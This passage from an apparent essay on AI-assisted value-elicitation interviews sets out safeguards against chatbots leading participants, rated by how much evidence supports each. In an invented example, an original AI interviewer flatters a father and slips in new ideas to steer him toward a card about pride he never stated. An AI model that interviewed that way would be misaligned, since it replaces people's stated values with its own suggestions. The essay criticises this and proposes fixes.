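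A delay before approval could let temporary influence fade. The extra effect of a neutral chat on people's values soon disappeared, so even a short break might help. But false memories from a chatbot can last a week, and by then people often forget which ideas came from an AI. A participant who returns after a week should therefore see their unaided statement and the marked phrases beside the card. Some participants may also drop out during the delay. If a fifth do, an organiser who wants 500 approved cards has to interview 625 people, and those who return may differ from those who don't.

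The organiser should also store objections with the card. In the published MGE interview, for example, the participant's condition about fellow Christians should have stayed attached to the card. Storing conditions takes almost no effort, but using them is harder because cards with conditions are more difficult to merge, and participants with similar cards may turn out to disagree.

The safeguards therefore differ a good deal in how much support they have.

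| Support | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| Experiments on other subjects found a benefit | Open questions first, asking whether "something" is missing, item-specific questions, written reasons, describing the AI's values |
| An experiment found no protection, but the safeguard provides a record | Unaided statement |
| Related findings make it a reasonable design | Repeating the person's words, no repeated request without a new draft, marked phrases, several drafts, "none of these", delay, stored objections |

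### The same interview, rewritten

In an invented example, a father has written that his ten-year-old son needs to do as he is told. The original interviewer steers the father towards a card about pride, while the revised one applies the safeguards.

| Step | Original wording | Revised wording |
|---|---|---|
| First follow-up | "Great point. So discipline matters because it gives him a sense of achievement?" | "You said he needs to do as he is told. Tell me more about that." |
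| Asking for criteria | "Do you look for signs that he feels proud?" | "You said you kept the tablet until the maths was done. What were you paying attention to when you decided that?" |
| Draft | One card, about pride in finished work | Two cards with his own phrases marked, one about keeping to a rule and one about what his sister learns from it |
| Approval | "Does this card accurately reflect what you value?" | "Is there something wrong or missing in these cards? You can also reject both." |
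| After an objection | "Would you be satisfied with the card as it is?" | "You said it should begin with doing as he is told. Here is a new version that does." |

The original follow-up leads him in all three ways Cairns-Lee and colleagues describe. "Great point" evaluates his answer, "discipline" and "achievement" are new content, and "because" presupposes a connection he never made. He can then reach an approved card by typing "yes" three times.

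He can't answer the revised follow-up with a yes. He describes an evening when he refused to return the tablet until his son had finished his maths, partly because the boy's sister was watching to see whether he would give in. The model could not have supplied that detail. Asking what he was paying attention to still presupposes that he was attending to something, which is hard to avoid in a method that asks for attentional policies. The revised interview would also take longer, because he has to write several sentences where the original needed a few words.

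### When people get too little help

The revised interview could also fail. If asked to say more, the father might answer, "Because I'm his father," and then repeat it. An interviewer that only repeated his words would end up with a slogan. MGE's more active questions are meant to solve this problem. A statement written without help can also misrepresent someone, as the business students' incomplete lists of objectives showed.

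People's need for help also varies. In *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026), writers welcomed an AI's ideas when they were stuck but disliked them when they had strong ideas of their own. One wanted the AI to help with brainstorming and otherwise "to stay quiet". People who interview children have to adapt in a similar way. Brown and colleagues cite research in which three- and four-year-olds responded best to specific questions about what they had already mentioned, rather than to the most open requests.

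A sensible interviewer would therefore give only as much help as the person needs. It could start with an open question and then repeat the person's own words. If that failed, it could explain that most people leave out something important and ask them to try again, which helped the business students think of more objectives. Next, it could name broad categories, such as other people, the child's future and the parent's own conduct. It would offer several contrasting examples only as a last step. After each hint, it would return to an open question, as the NICHD protocol recommends.

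The software could record how much help a parent received before each line of their card was written. If pride appeared mainly on the cards of parents who had seen examples, the organiser would have reason to suspect the examples. But those parents might also differ from parents who needed no help, so a proper test would show examples to a random half of those who were stuck. Discarding every line that followed a hint would be a poor solution, because it would favour people who find it easy to describe their values and leave out many of the people the interview was meant to help.
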